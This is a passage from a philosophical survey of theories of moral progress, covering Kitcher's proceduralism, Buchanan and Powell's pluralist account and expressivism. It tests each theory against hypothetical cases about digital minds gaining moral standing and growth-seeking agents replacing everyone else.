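If a conversation followed every rule and ended by restoring slavery, a pure proceduralist would have to call that progress, though hardly anybody would agree. *Prospects* holds that a theory with this consequence would not be a theory of moral progress at all. The proceduralist's best answer is that this could not happen, because the future slaves would be taking part, and everyone would know what slavery is like and regard the others with sympathy and as equals. This is plausible, but it relies on equality and sympathy, which are already moral ideals. Well-informed people who bargained only for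 their own advantage might easily agree on servitude for the weakest. If we prefer Kitcher's rules because they lead to better results, we are judging results by a standard other than the procedure, so we are no longer pure proceduralists.

False consciousness causes more trouble, because the conversation may never start if nobody objects. *Prospects* considers a society in which everyone, including the women, accepts that women should lead confined lives. If they accept it because of a factual mistake, such as the belief that women cannot benefit from education, the requirement of good information deals with it. If they have made no such mistake, Kitcher would still have the society review its assumptions, but *Prospects* finds nothing in the procedure to justify this. The women may have acquired their outlook under male authority, but it does not follow that they would reject it under better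 conditions. A pure proceduralist also cannot say that the outlook misses an independent truth. So either nobody has a duty to seek progress where nobody complains, or there is a standard outside the procedure. *Prospects* is inclined to give up the duty, on the ground that people can hardly ever discover a moral problem unless others tell them about it.

A better defence of periodic reviews is that experience shows people often have complaints they are afraid to make or do not know how to express, and a review can bring these out. This defence requires no outside standard, but it justifies only looking for complaints. If the women still have none after a thorough and honest review, a pure proceduralist has no reason to change anything.

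### Progress as learning

Jaeggi (2025), one of Kitcher's commentators, defends a related view. In *Précis*, she describes progress as a process of solving problems and learning from experience, without a goal fixed in advance. Pinkard (2025), in *Forms of Life*, notes that Jaeggi accepts Kitcher's distinction between progress from and progress towards. She regards regression as a failure to learn. She hopes this account will let her condemn Nazism and welcome the end of slavery without ranking all societies by a Western ideal.

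Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, doubts that progress can be defined as "learning". Opponents of immigration in the United States and Germany say that experience has taught them to restrict it. Fuerstein thinks they are badly wrong, but he explains why by appealing to the facts and to moral views about how a society should treat people, not to how these opponents learned. Jaeggi argues that such movements deny reality, for example by treating traditional gender roles as natural. But a person could agree that these roles are conventional and still want to live by them.

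Fuerstein prefers John Dewey's approach, which judges a change by its outcome, namely whether people become more satisfied with their society on reflection, given good information and sympathy for one another. This approach gives clearer grounds for condemning a strict gender hierarchy, but it openly relies on liberal values such as equality. Fuerstein admits that it will tend to rank Sweden above Pakistan. *Trust the Process* (2025) questions whether this is so bad, arguing that it is not inherently objectionable to identify particular changes as progress. Jaeggi's worry about colonial arrogance is a good reason to make such judgments carefully, but it does not show that a process can replace them.

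### Problems, solutions and facts

Amanda Roth, whose account Sauer discusses in *Moral Teleology* (2023), understands progress as improved problem-solving. A problem arises when people experience conflict among their factual beliefs, values and lives. To solve it, they may revise anything, including the goals they started with.

Sauer's first objection is that this account may not be an alternative to moral realism. What counts as a problem depends on what people want, but whether a proposed solution works depends on the facts. This is true, but the facts need not be moral ones. An anti-realist can agree that whether a vaccine prevents a disease does not depend on what anyone thinks. The objection would succeed only if a solution had to be independently *right* as well as effective.

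He also argues that solving a problem is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral progress. It is not necessary because, when the law of retaliation began to punish killers instead of their relatives, the only problem solved seems to have been that the old rule was wrong. Roth has the reasonable reply that a family about to lose an innocent child had a problem in her sense, whether or not anyone had yet called the rule unjust.

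The other half of the objection is stronger. Forcibly sterilising all minors would end teenage pregnancy, but few people would call that moral progress. Roth answers that a real solution must not create more serious problems, and that what counts as a solution depends on background values. But an anti-natalist, who thinks it wrong to bring new people into existence, might welcome the sterilisations. Roth can explain why forced surgery is a more serious problem than teenage pregnancy only by relying on values that the anti-natalist may not share. Her account describes well how people revise their values, but it can't be used to rank problems without relying on some of those values.

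### Was slavery always wrong?

If progress comes from a process, it is unclear how to judge what people did before that process took place. Wilson, in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, starts from the fact that most of us readily judge slavery and gladiatorial combat to have been wrong in ancient times too. Sauer describes her solution, which compares moral claims to scientific conjectures that inquiry later ratifies. A judgment about late-term abortion, for example, stands for a web of beliefs about what a fetus is, how doctors perform abortions and how abortions affect women and society. People test these beliefs together, as chemists tested the claim that oxygen explains combustion. Once inquiry has ratified a judgment, we may say that it was always true. Wilson even allows us to say that if an asteroid had destroyed the earth before anyone found out that Roman fathers were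 wrong to kill their infants, it would still have been true.

Sauer asks what could make that last claim true other than an independent moral fact. We say that oxygen always explained combustion because oxygen existed, and behaved as it does now, before any chemist noticed it. Wilson could reply that a moral claim is true if inquiry *would* ratify it, but she would then need to explain why inquiry would do so. Part of the explanation is factual, since infants feel pain whatever Romans believed, and people's views move in one direction as they understand this better. But the web also contains the judgment that an infant's pain matters, and nothing supports that judgment in the way oxygen supports the claim about combustion. Unless Wilson can explain why inquirers would keep the judgment, her model supports "always" less well for morality than for chemistry.

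### People who become better

Constructivists hold that moral truths exist only as a result of some way of reasoning or valuing. Arruda (2016), in *The Varieties of Moral Improvement*, argues that they need an account of progress at least as urgently as realists do. At a minimum, she says, progress gives people the opportunity to know moral facts and act on them, whether or not these facts depend on minds. For a constructivist, progress also requires that people can be moved by the right kind of moral judgment. An employer who stops discriminating only because of the fines has changed his behaviour without becoming a better person.

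Arruda tests three versions of constructivism. In Sharon Street's Humean version, people's reasons depend on what they already value. Christine Korsgaard derives moral requirements from what it takes to be an agent. Carla Bagnoli holds that we must be able to justify the conclusions of our practical reasoning to other rational persons, and that feelings such as respect are essential to this reasoning. Arruda concludes that only Bagnoli's version fully explains how moral improvement is possible. Street's version might struggle because a person whose cruel values fit together perfectly seems to have nothing to correct.

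Her condition makes progress depend partly on people's character. This fits Woolman's change of mind but fits legal reform less well. A law can free slaves long before their former owners become better people, and the freed people would rightly reject the claim that there was no progress until then.

### Who takes part?

Case A, in which inquiry and argument lead descendants to give digital minds full moral weight, seems to fit these views well. If descendants believe that the minds suffer and care about suffering, but still ignore the minds' suffering, they have the kind of conflict that, for Roth, calls for a solution. Arruda would add that they should come to act out of concern for the minds, not fear of a penalty.

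But the case as described leaves open who did the arguing. If the descendants talked only among themselves, they repeated the main defect of the debate about slavery. The change could still be progress by Kitcher's definition if participants in a conversation where the digital minds were represented would endorse it and keep endorsing it. A stricter proceduralist would want the digital minds to take part themselves. Either way, Kitcher's method starts with resentment, but a designer might build minds that suffer without resenting how people treat them. Periodic review might still help, because Kitcher measures its urgency by the suffering and confinement that would follow if the accepted assumptions were wrong.

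In Case C, agents who value only growth replace everyone else, and nobody complains. *Prospects* concludes that on a view like Kitcher's there are no problems where there are no challenges, so nothing would start an inquiry. Periodic review would not obviously help, since it is a search for ideals that a society denies to some group, and everyone in this world has the same ideal. Still, the replacement does not count as progress under Kitcher's definition. People who care about more than growth would have a stake in the old situation, and it is hard to imagine them endorsing the replacement in a well-informed conversation. The growth-seekers could not carry on that conversation either, because participants must give weight to one another's wishes for more than strategic reasons. But Kitcher defines only progress, so it does not follow that the replacement is a decline, and a pure proceduralist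 would need something more to call it one.

Kitcher's earlier account includes all human beings in the conversation, while *Moral Progress* refers to stakeholders, a term that could include AI agents. *Prospects* says that the question of who counts as potentially affected is tricky for him, and that he addresses it only briefly in *The Ethical Project*. An AI agent with its own wishes would seem to have a stake. A million copies of it with the same wishes might add only one perspective, but a scheme for balancing wishes could also count how many individuals hold each one, and Kitcher prescribes no particular scheme. In *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, on the blog Justice Everywhere, Julia Hermann reports that he thinks technology can make such conversations easier, which leaves open whether a machine could take part in one.

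He also told Hermann that a conversation about global warming must represent future generations, and that sympathising with people not yet born takes moral imagination, which schools should develop. This seems feasible when we can assume that they will want food, safety and a tolerable climate. It is much harder when the decision is about what future beings will value. If present people choose growth-seekers as their successors, the growth-seekers will approve of the choice, but human successors would probably approve of being chosen too. Only one group will ever exist, so we can't decide whom to represent just by saying "those who will come after us". We could represent only individuals who will exist whatever we decide, but that would exclude nearly everyone beyond the next few generations.

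## Buchanan and Powell: several kinds of progress and no fixed standard

Kitcher measures progress by what a morality does for people, and a pure proceduralist measures it by how people arrive at a change. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think settling on any single measure is a mistake. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) they describe many kinds of progress, leave the list open, and expect later generations to correct it.

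### Neither functionalist nor committed to realism

Buchanan and Powell reject functionalist accounts of moral progress, although readers often group them with Kitcher because much of their book is about how morality evolved. They accept that early morality helped groups to cooperate, but they deny that serving this or any other function is what makes a change progress. They argue that functionalist accounts can't explain some important kinds of progress, such as better treatment of people who contribute nothing to cooperation.

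Buchanan and Powell also decline to choose between realism and anti-realism. When they call an account of progress provisional, they mean that our knowledge is limited, which both realists and anti-realists can accept. Their critics disagree about whether they stay neutral. Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, reads their book as an attempt to reconcile moral realism with Darwinian naturalism. Lewens (2019), in *The Progress of Moral Evolution*, suggests that they exaggerate how far their view commits them to a form of realism. By contrast, FitzPatrick (2019), in *Moral Progress for Evolved Rational Creatures*, argues that if some of their assumptions need irreducibly normative facts, even their explanation of how moral beliefs changed may need such facts.

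An anti-realist can use the account because its central terms, such as "valid moral norm", leave open what makes a norm valid. A constructivist can say that valid norms are those that some ideal way of reasoning would yield, an option that Buchanan and Powell discuss. An expressivist would first have to explain what people are doing when they call a norm valid or admit that they may be wrong about its validity. The account therefore needs a separate explanation of moral judgment, and it is compatible with several.

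### Ten kinds of progress

Buchanan and Powell sort their examples of progress into ten types. The most familiar is better compliance with valid norms. Several others involve the concepts people use to make moral judgments. People once held someone responsible merely for causing harm, and later began to consider what the person had known and intended. The new concept of sexual harassment let victims say what was wrong with how others treated them. Honour used to mean chastity in a woman and readiness to fight in a man, and it came to include integrity and a reluctance to use violence. People may also reason more consistently or be moved by sympathy for more than their own family or group. They may also better understand which beings have moral standing, what justice covers and what morality itself is.

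The last two types are opposites. In proper moralization, people rightly come to condemn what they used to permit, such as duelling or forced sex within marriage. In proper demoralization, they rightly stop condemning something, such as lending money at interest or marriage between people of different races.

A theory with one criterion will struggle to cover all this. Peter Singer popularized the idea of an expanding circle of moral concern, but when people stop condemning moneylenders, they make progress without widening the circle. Widening the circle can also be a mistake. If a society gives moral standing to a sacred object, and protecting the object places unacceptable burdens on people, removing it from the circle is progress. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, still calls the expanding circle the dominant view of moral progress, but argues for a pluralist account instead.

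Buchanan and Powell call their list of types of moral progress provisional for two reasons. First, some types may reduce to others. Better moral concepts, for example, may count as moral progress only when they lead to better conduct, motives or character. Second, some types may not be progress at all. Buchanan and Powell suggest that even the norm against unmarried women having children might have been worth keeping for a time in an unjust society that gives poor mothers little support. They also expect new types that nobody can now imagine.

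The concept of progress may itself change. Buchanan and Powell contrast the end of slavery in the British Empire, which they describe as bloodless, with its end in the United States, which took a civil war that killed around 700,000 combatants. If people increasingly found ways to improve their morality without such loss of life, that would be "meta-moral progress", an improvement in how people achieve progress. Eventually people might refuse to call any change moral progress unless they had achieved it this way. Kitcher's definition cannot include such a condition. The stricter concept would not obviously be an improvement, because American abolition might no longer count as progress, and the people it freed would have good reason to object. Buchanan and Powell leave open whether the revision would be reasonable, but they insist that a good account should allow for it.

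### The argument from human error

Buchanan and Powell fix no standard mainly because people have so often been wrong about morality, even when, like slaveholders, they were confident. Psychologists have documented motivated reasoning and false beliefs that persist after correction, and there is no reason to think people today are immune. If we defined progress as closer compliance with the norms we now accept, we would build our own mistakes into the definition.

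Buchanan and Powell think that this argument works whether or not moral realism is true. A realist could escape it only by claiming that human beings can already discern all the moral facts. A constructivist faces the same problem because people never reason under ideal conditions, so claims about what ideal reasoning would yield, and estimates of how close we have come to it, are partly guesses. Buchanan and Powell add that the many crimes people have committed in the name of progress give us a moral reason for modesty.

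We can argue from past errors only if we can recognise some of them, so such an argument cannot support doubt about everything. Buchanan and Powell accept this, and think we should trust a moral judgment more when the people making it have good factual information, hear from those with other points of view and deal with one another as equals. They cite Tocqueville's example of a letter that a French aristocrat wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. She is plainly a caring grandmother, but she mentions in passing that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, and she approves of the example this sets. Tocqueville thought that only great inequality could have made her so callous towards her neighbours.

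Inequality can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. Where women may not study, few can show what they are capable of, so everyday experience seems to confirm that they are incapable. A society may therefore have to reduce an injustice before most of its members can see it clearly. This helps an anti-realist, because the mistake about women's abilities is factual and people can identify it without independent moral facts. But the grandmother may have had her facts right. To say that she judged badly, rather than simply cared about different things, one has to hold that equality improves moral judgment as well as factual belief, which a convinced aristocrat would deny.

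### Ideals too near and too far

Buchanan and Powell argue against measuring progress by closeness to an ideal society, using a dilemma from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal resembles our own society, we may know enough to judge it, but it will probably be parochial, because the unjust arrangements we want to escape have shaped our idea of what would be better. If the ideal is very different, we do not know enough to say that it is ideal. We would have to know that its parts could exist together, that living in it would be best for its inhabitants, that its further consequences would be good, that people could reach it by acceptable means, and that falling short of it would not ruin what made it attractive.

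Suppose someone proposes a society in which everybody loves everybody equally and works only for the general welfare. Buchanan and Powell reply that we must ask for whom this would be best. If the inhabitants are like us, we have little idea whether they would flourish in such unfamiliar conditions. If the proposer answers that the society will have shaped its inhabitants to fit it, we have little reason to believe that either, because we don't know enough about what such beings would be like.

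A vaguer ideal doesn't help. "A just society in which everyone flourishes" is neither parochial nor beyond our knowledge, but it becomes one or the other as soon as anyone fills in the details. Buchanan and Powell therefore mostly agree with Gaus's advice to make modest improvements on the present. They admit that this could leave deep injustices untouched, but they think the risk is smaller where disadvantaged people have a real voice and society tolerates bold experiments in living.

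The dilemma applies to ideals used as the ultimate standard. It does not rule out comparing two conditions that we understand fairly well, or judging some distant futures.

### Strangers and water fleas

The second half of the account is an empirical theory about one type of progress, greater inclusivity. Buchanan and Powell developed it against writers they call evoconservatives, who hold that evolution made humans tribal and that hopes for a much more inclusive morality are therefore unrealistic. In the usual evolutionary explanation, morality arose because it helped members of a group cooperate against other groups, and concern for outsiders would have been a disadvantage.

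Buchanan and Powell compare exclusive morality to the armour of the water flea. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect the chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. The armour is useful when predators are about, but it uses energy and slows the flea down. Buchanan and Powell propose that humans similarly develop hostile or indifferent attitudes to outsiders when they detect signs that outsiders may attack them, exploit them, compete for scarce resources or bring disease. But groups that feared all strangers lost the benefits of trade, marriage and alliances with them, so natural selection would have favoured people who could respond either way. Buchanan and Powell first call this mechanism a toggle, but allow that a dial may be the better image, since moralities can be more or less inclusive.

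They add three hypotheses to this model. The first is that inclusive morality is a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of early human life. They had already used the phrase in a 2016 article, *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*. Gibbard finds the term strange, since they don't mean that people would lose little by doing without inclusivity. The second hypothesis is that gains in inclusivity can erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe that they have. The third is that ordinary biases and poor sources of information can lead people to believe this when it is false, especially if powerful people have an interest in spreading the belief. In his *Précis* of *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan (2020) applies a similar idea to politics, where tribal thinking makes ordinary disagreements look like emergencies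 that suspend the usual moral limits.

The evidence includes Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill's finding that, across cultures, populations with more infectious disease tend to be more xenophobic and more attached to their own group. Hostility to minorities and foreigners tends to rise in severe economic downturns, and outbreaks of deadly disease have led people to demand unusually harsh treatment of immigrants. Large movements against slavery and cruelty to animals began only when productivity in Britain and western Europe was rising fast, from the middle of the eighteenth century. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in many societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. The stranger says in advance which offers he would accept, and if the actual offer is not one of them, neither player gets anything. People from societies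 with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly.

This evidence fits the model, but much of it would also fit other explanations. Richer societies also have more schools, newspapers and courts, and results from the ultimatum game show that institutions affect how people treat strangers, but not that an evolved switch is responsible. Buchanan and Powell grant that nobody knows the developmental pathway through which the cues would work. Clarke asks why they assume an innate mechanism when morality might be entirely cultural. She also points out that a water flea is armoured or unarmoured for life after a short period early on, whereas their argument would work better if people could switch throughout their lives. To answer the evoconservatives, however, Buchanan and Powell need only the weaker claim that human beings can respond either way, which the history of the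 last three centuries supports well.

Moral progress also takes effort, even in favourable conditions. British abolitionists arranged speaking tours by freed Africans to refute the belief that Africans were not rational, sent artists on to slave ships under false pretences to draw what they saw, and supplied clergymen with ready-made sermons. Widespread literacy and a government that responded to public opinion made these methods effective. Buchanan and Powell do not think the trend towards justice is inevitable, or perhaps even probable.

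### Three criticisms of the model

Sauer (2019) argues in *Butchering Benevolence* that accepting the luxury-good hypothesis means conceding most of the evoconservatives' position. According to the model, the societies that most need inclusivity, those torn by poverty and ethnic violence, are the least likely to develop it. Sauer prefers remedies that don't depend on wider sympathy. People can lose their disgust at a group, or learn to feel disgust at those who persecute it, and he thinks evolution sets few limits on what disgusts us. Institutions can also work without good motives, as when a market lets millions of strangers benefit one another although few of them care about the others.

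Buchanan and Powell have a partial answer, since they accept that medicine, trade and better farming can improve harsh conditions before attitudes change. Sauer adds a reason to concentrate on such measures. But disgust can turn as easily against the victims of persecution as against their persecutors. And a market that makes strangers useful to one another improves the world before it improves morality, if it ever improves morality at all. We still need an account like Buchanan and Powell's to explain how people come to think differently about outsiders.

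In a 2019 review, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly object that the book leaves out much of what makes life good. They cite a study of more than 1.5 million people in 166 nations, which found that strong social relationships are "virtually necessary" for being very happy. The nation states and global markets that developed alongside inclusive values may also have weakened families and local communities, so that people made moral progress in one respect and regressed in another. Pluralists can accept this more easily than anyone else, and Buchanan and Powell say that wider commitments could weaken people's commitments to their own group too much. But they say little about how to weigh these commitments against each other, and they warn that some gains and losses may not be comparable. Brownstein and Kelly also regret that the book has little on climate change, which could bring back the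 conditions that the model associates with exclusion.

Kim Sterelny makes a deeper criticism in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?* He agrees that human morality is flexible but thinks that Buchanan and Powell beg the question against people who believe that obligations arise from particular relationships and so hold mainly within a group. Buchanan and Powell also give no account of the natural facts that would make inclusive norms the right ones. A water flea is not defective for having armour or for lacking it. Likewise, if human morality has two settings, we cannot learn from the biology of the switch which is better.

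*Reply to Comments* lists similar complaints, including that one needs a moral theory before one can theorise about progress. The book suggests a reply. Exclusion often rests on false beliefs about outsiders or the threat they pose, and Buchanan and Powell cite research that links exclusive attitudes with dogmatism and a dislike of uncertainty. If so, harsh conditions make people worse at examining their values, and we have reason to trust the judgments they reach in safety. This reply works against someone whose hostility depends on a mistake. But a person could know all the relevant facts, examine her values patiently and still believe that she owes strangers very little. She might say that comfort has made the rest of us forget what we owe our own people. Buchanan and Powell can answer her only with the moral judgment that strangers matter. An anti-realist may be content with that, since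 on most anti-realist views moral argument has to start from a commitment of this kind.

### The capacity to revise norms

Safety and prosperity may allow people to include outsiders, but something else must lead them to do it, which Buchanan and Powell call open-ended normativity. This is people's capacity to reflect on the norms they follow, revise them and change their behaviour to match, even when doing so reduces their evolutionary fitness. Buchanan and Powell introduce it to explain what they call the inclusivist anomaly. One example is that many countries now spend a lot of money enforcing laws against cruelty to animals, although these laws don't serve their supporters' selfish interests. Evolution would not have favoured early human groups that protected animals in this way, because those groups depended on animals for food, skins and labour.

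Buchanan and Powell also argue that inclusive moral concern is not simply a by-product of older traits such as empathy or a liking for consistency. People had those traits for tens of thousands of years before inclusive moralities became common, and a by-product should appear at about the same time as its cause. This argument is weaker than it looks, because open-ended normativity might be just as old. Buchanan and Powell say that open-ended normativity may work only in favourable conditions, but a defender of the by-product theory could say the same about empathy.

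Gibbard admires the book and accepts that moral judgments help to cause social change, but he isn't sure what the new term explains. People who examine their norms can change them in many ways, some of them for the worse. To explain abolition, we need to know why reflection led towards concern for slaves and not, say, to a more consistent defence of slavery. Gibbard suspects that much of the answer is that people are moved by the question "How would you feel if it were done to you?", but this leaves unexplained why and when the question moves them. Buchanan and Powell concede in their closing pages that they do not see clearly how this capacity fits into a properly evolutionary theory.

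The gap matters more for predictions than for the definition of progress. If we don't know what steers human reflection, we have little basis for saying where it will lead next. The definition is less affected because open-ended normativity is a capacity to revise norms, whether well or badly, so we can't show that a change was progress just by showing that people reflected before they made it.

### Is the account too vague?

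Buchanan and Powell raise the objection that their own list is empty. Almost every entry contains a word such as "better", "valid" or "proper". A movement to restore hereditary slavery could describe its aim as a better understanding of moral status, and nothing in the list would show that it was wrong. The list also doesn't help two people who disagree about whether the growing acceptance of some practice is proper demoralization.

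Buchanan and Powell reply that nobody has a unified theory of morality from which a unified theory of progress could follow. Some utilitarians and Kantians claim to have one, but neither group has derived the whole of morality from its master principle. If morality has no single foundation, we shouldn't expect progress to have one.

This is a good reason for not inventing a formula, but the account still excludes the view that progress consists only in wider concern or only in smoother cooperation. Nor does a plan count as progress merely because it brings us nearer to a distant utopia. The account also helps us identify judgments to distrust. The movement to restore slavery would have to ignore the people it wanted to enslave, and would almost certainly rely on false beliefs about them. These tests help us decide whether we are in a good position to judge, but we ultimately condemn the movement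 because slavery is a terrible wrong, and that judgment comes from our morality, not from the theory of progress. The theory therefore doesn't settle moral disputes by itself, though Kitcher's functions and the proceduralists' rules also needed moral judgments to settle the decisive questions.

### Digital minds, growth-seekers and the limits of a human model

In Case A, descendants come to give full moral weight to digital minds after inquiry and argument. This would be several types of progress. The descendants understand better which beings have moral standing, they reason more consistently, and they bring about the change by using their moral capacities, which Buchanan and Powell require for progress in the most robust sense. This verdict depends on the stipulation that the digital minds can suffer. If they could not, giving them full weight would resemble worshipping a sacred object,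 and might be a harmful mistake. Buchanan and Powell think that wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one, but they don't treat inclusion as always safe. They also distinguish moral standing from the highest moral status. Someone could be sure that it was progress to stop ignoring the digital minds, but less sure about ranking their interests equally with everyone else's.

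If the descendants in Case A are human, the threat-cue model also suggests when such a change is likely. People who feel secure should find it easier to include digital minds than people who see them as competitors for work or energy, or who merely hear politicians call them that.

In Case C, agents who value only growth replace everyone else. This fits none of the kinds of progress on the list. The newcomers do not comply better with valid norms, and they do not have finer moral concepts or wider sympathy. They seem to have no moral motives at all. Buchanan and Powell say that the inhabitants of a distant ideal are so unlike us that we can't know what is good for them. If the same is true of the growth-seekers, that is a reason not to call their world ideal. It is a much weaker reason not to call the replacement a loss, because we know a good deal about what disappears, including every being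 who cared about anything besides growth.

Another reason for concern is that the account is provisional. Buchanan and Powell can leave their standard unfinished because they expect people to keep finding and correcting their errors. Agents who value only growth may examine their methods endlessly, but they would have no motive to ask whether growth is worth having. If leaving the future to them was a mistake, nobody would be left who could discover it. This alone does not prove that the replacement is a decline, since the list of types never says that the capacity for revision is good in itself. But it would be odd for Buchanan and Powell to rely on future correction and be indifferent to a change that ends it.

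The threat-cue model does not help predict how AI agents would behave. It is a hypothesis about a species whose ancestors lived in small groups, feared infection from strangers and sometimes gained by trading with them, and AI agents have no such ancestry. Abundance might make them more generous to outsiders, less generous, or neither, and the evidence about parasites and ultimatum games does not favour any of these possibilities. The model would also no longer apply to our biological descendants if they had altered the psychology it describes.

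The definition of open-ended normativity, by contrast, does not require a particular evolutionary history, so a digital mind could in principle examine its norms and act on the result. This makes Gibbard's question more pressing. When people reflect, they usually start with some sympathy for others and some idea of what it is like to be hurt. An agent without these starting points might reflect just as carefully and reach quite different conclusions.

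## Expressivism: progress as improvement by standards we endorse

Buchanan and Powell do not explain what someone is doing when she calls a norm valid. Expressivists explain it by saying that moral judgments express attitudes or plans rather than describe moral facts. A person who judges slavery wrong opposes it, and her opposition guides what she does and what she will tolerate from others. When she calls its abolition progress, she ranks the attitudes that people came to have above the ones they gave up.

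Expressivism can seem to make progress too easy to claim. Everyone prefers their own attitudes, as Prinz observed, so every generation could call the change to its own attitudes progress. Expressivists therefore have to show that someone can rank attitudes by standards that her own attitudes might fail to meet.

### Attitudes to attitudes

Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer accepted that "stealing is wrong" is neither true nor false. Simon Blackburn agreed with them that moral judgments express attitudes, but he saw nothing wrong with ordinary moral talk. In his programme, quasi-realism, he tries to justify talk of moral truth, knowledge and error while starting only from attitudes.

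In *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, an interview with Dall'Agnol (2002), Blackburn describes the main obstacle to expressivism, which Peter Geach had pointed out in the 1960s. "It's good to be kind to your mother" might be a sort of cheer for kindness to mothers. But people also say that if it's good to be kind to your mother, then it's good to be kind to your father, and a cheer makes no sense after "if". Claims about progress raise the same problem. Someone may argue that if abolition was progress, then ending forced labour in prisons would be too, and an expressivist has to explain what "abolition was progress" expresses in that sentence.

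The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism* describes two ways of doing this. On the slow track, the quasi-realist takes one construction at a time and works out a logic for attitudes that mirrors the ordinary logic of statements. On the fast track, she first shows that moral sentences can be true or false, and the other constructions then need no special treatment. The fast track usually relies on a deflationary view of truth, on which "it is true that slavery is wrong" adds nothing to "slavery is wrong".

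Deflationism makes it easy to call moral judgments true, but it does not rank attitudes. Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, points out that it only lets me restate the judgments I already make, so it can't help me understand how I might be mistaken. McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, finds the crucial extra step in Blackburn's *Spreading the Word* (1984), which is that we also evaluate the sensibilities our attitudes come from. Sensibilities are standing tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain features of a situation, and we approve of them, disapprove of them and argue about them. Someone who likes vanilla ice cream needn't think less of a person who likes chocolate, but an opponent of slavery does think less of a sensibility that responds to a slave auction only with interest in the prices.

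In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn says he admires sensibilities that are informed, sensitive, mature, imaginative and coherent. An expressivist who also admires these qualities can use them to compare a typical slaveholder with an abolitionist. The slaveholder had probably never asked slaves about their lives or seriously imagined somebody selling his own children. He also professed a duty to love his neighbour but made an exception for people he owned. If the abolitionist did better in these respects, the expressivist has grounds for ranking the abolitionist's outlook higher besides the fact that she shares it. By the same standards, if people in some earlier century responded more perceptively to the dying than we do, she should call the change since then a loss.

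Gibbard, a leading expressivist who also reviewed Buchanan and Powell's book, describes moral judgment in terms of plans. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he observes that people can make plans for situations they will never be in, such as Caesar's at the Rubicon. To judge that a colonist ought to have refused to buy a slave is to plan to refuse if in that colonist's position, with his opportunities and his neighbours. Someone who judges otherwise has a conflicting plan for the same situation, so the two really disagree, even though neither is describing a moral fact. People can also plan which norms to accept, and Gibbard had earlier called the norms that govern this choice higher-order norms. Someone who thinks in this way judges a change to be progress if her higher-order norms favour the norms that people adopted over the ones they dropped.

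Higher-order norms can also be mistaken. Blackburn explains how we revise them with Neurath's image of a boat at sea, which Kitcher also uses. We stand on one part of the boat while we inspect the others. A woman might ask whether her harsh views on punishment come from fear, and decide that they do. Later she might ask whether her distrust of fear is itself a prejudice that comes from having always lived in safe places. She can examine any of her standards, but never all of them at once, because she needs some of them to examine the others. Gamester considers the alternative, in which norms form a hierarchy and we judge each level by the one above. He finds it unattractive because we would have no higher norms by which to judge the highest level.

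### If people came to like cruelty

Even if moral judgments express attitudes, it does not follow that cruelty would become right if everybody came to enjoy it. Someone who says "Cruelty would still be wrong if we came to like it" is expressing her present attitude to cruelty in an imagined situation where people like it. Their feelings are part of what she is judging, and she does not adopt them to judge it. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, applies the point to killing children for fun. There are possible worlds in which he does not disapprove of it, but his actual attitude is to disapprove of it in those worlds too.

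Suppose a pill made people enjoy the sight of animals in pain. If the wrongness of cruelty depended on our attitudes, giving people the pill would reduce wrongdoing. But an opponent of cruelty would be horrified by the pill, because she objects to the animals' pain rather than to her own distress at seeing it, and the pill would leave that pain unchanged. Expressivists therefore reject the view that "wrong" means "disapproved of by us". On their view, a future society that learned to love cruelty would have become worse, even if its members were content.

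Those members would presumably say the same about us. The expressivist replies that they would be wrong, which again expresses her own attitude. Many readers feel cheated by this, because they want something other than attitudes to settle the matter, but expressivists think nothing else can. Lenman says that the independence of moral truth from our opinions is a feature of our outlook, and that "of course it's just our outlook". His admission does not weaken the judgment that cruelty is wrong, but it means nobody should expect expressivism to supply an argument that would move a contented sadist.

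### Standards from inside or outside morality

McDowell agrees with Blackburn that we have to earn the right to speak of moral truth. He has in mind a danger described by Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that modern people can no longer distinguish between giving someone a reason to change her moral views and merely manipulating her. If MacIntyre is right, winning a moral dispute shows only that one side had better techniques of persuasion, and it makes little sense to call any change of attitude an improvement. To earn the right to speak of moral truth, we therefore need a serious conception of better and worse reasons.

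McDowell objects that Blackburn tries to rank sensibilities from outside ethics. He illustrates this with humour. Someone who thought funniness was just a projection of our amusement would have to say what makes one sense of humour better than another without relying on judgments about what is funny, and it is hard to see what else she could rely on. McDowell thinks we learn what a good sense of humour is by coming to understand what is really funny. In the same way, we use ethical concepts, including the ones we are examining, to work out which ethical sensibilities are better.

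The objection would be serious if Blackburn could use only standards that presuppose no moral views. Information and coherence may be such standards, but they rule out little, because a slaveholder could be well informed and perfectly consistent. Sensitivity and maturity rule out much more, but nobody can apply them without some idea of what deserves a response. A duellist is highly sensitive to insults, for example, and we have to judge whether insults deserve that response. According to McDowell, Blackburn seems to derive some further standards from the function of ethics in securing social order and cooperation. If that were his only source, he would face Smith's objection to Kitcher, since a society that has pacified its women may be very orderly.

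The image of the boat suggests a better answer, because the planks we stand on can be moral convictions. An expressivist can therefore judge a well-ordered society by her sympathy for the people it neglects, and so accept most of what McDowell says about ranking. They would still disagree about whether moral sentiments explain moral features or whether, as McDowell puts it, the two are siblings, with neither explaining the other. Her ranking of abolition above slavery does not require settling this disagreement, but it rests on values that a consistent slaveholder might not share.

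### Truth as what survives improvement

In *Spreading the Word*, Blackburn uses this kind of ranking to construct a notion of moral truth. He imagines us taking every opportunity to improve our current attitudes, for example by correcting factual mistakes, imagining other lives more vividly and removing inconsistencies. The limit of this process would be the best possible set of attitudes. A moral claim is true if the attitude it expresses belongs to that set. Kitcher similarly defines moral truth as what survives endless progressive transitions, but he starts from problems rather than attitudes.

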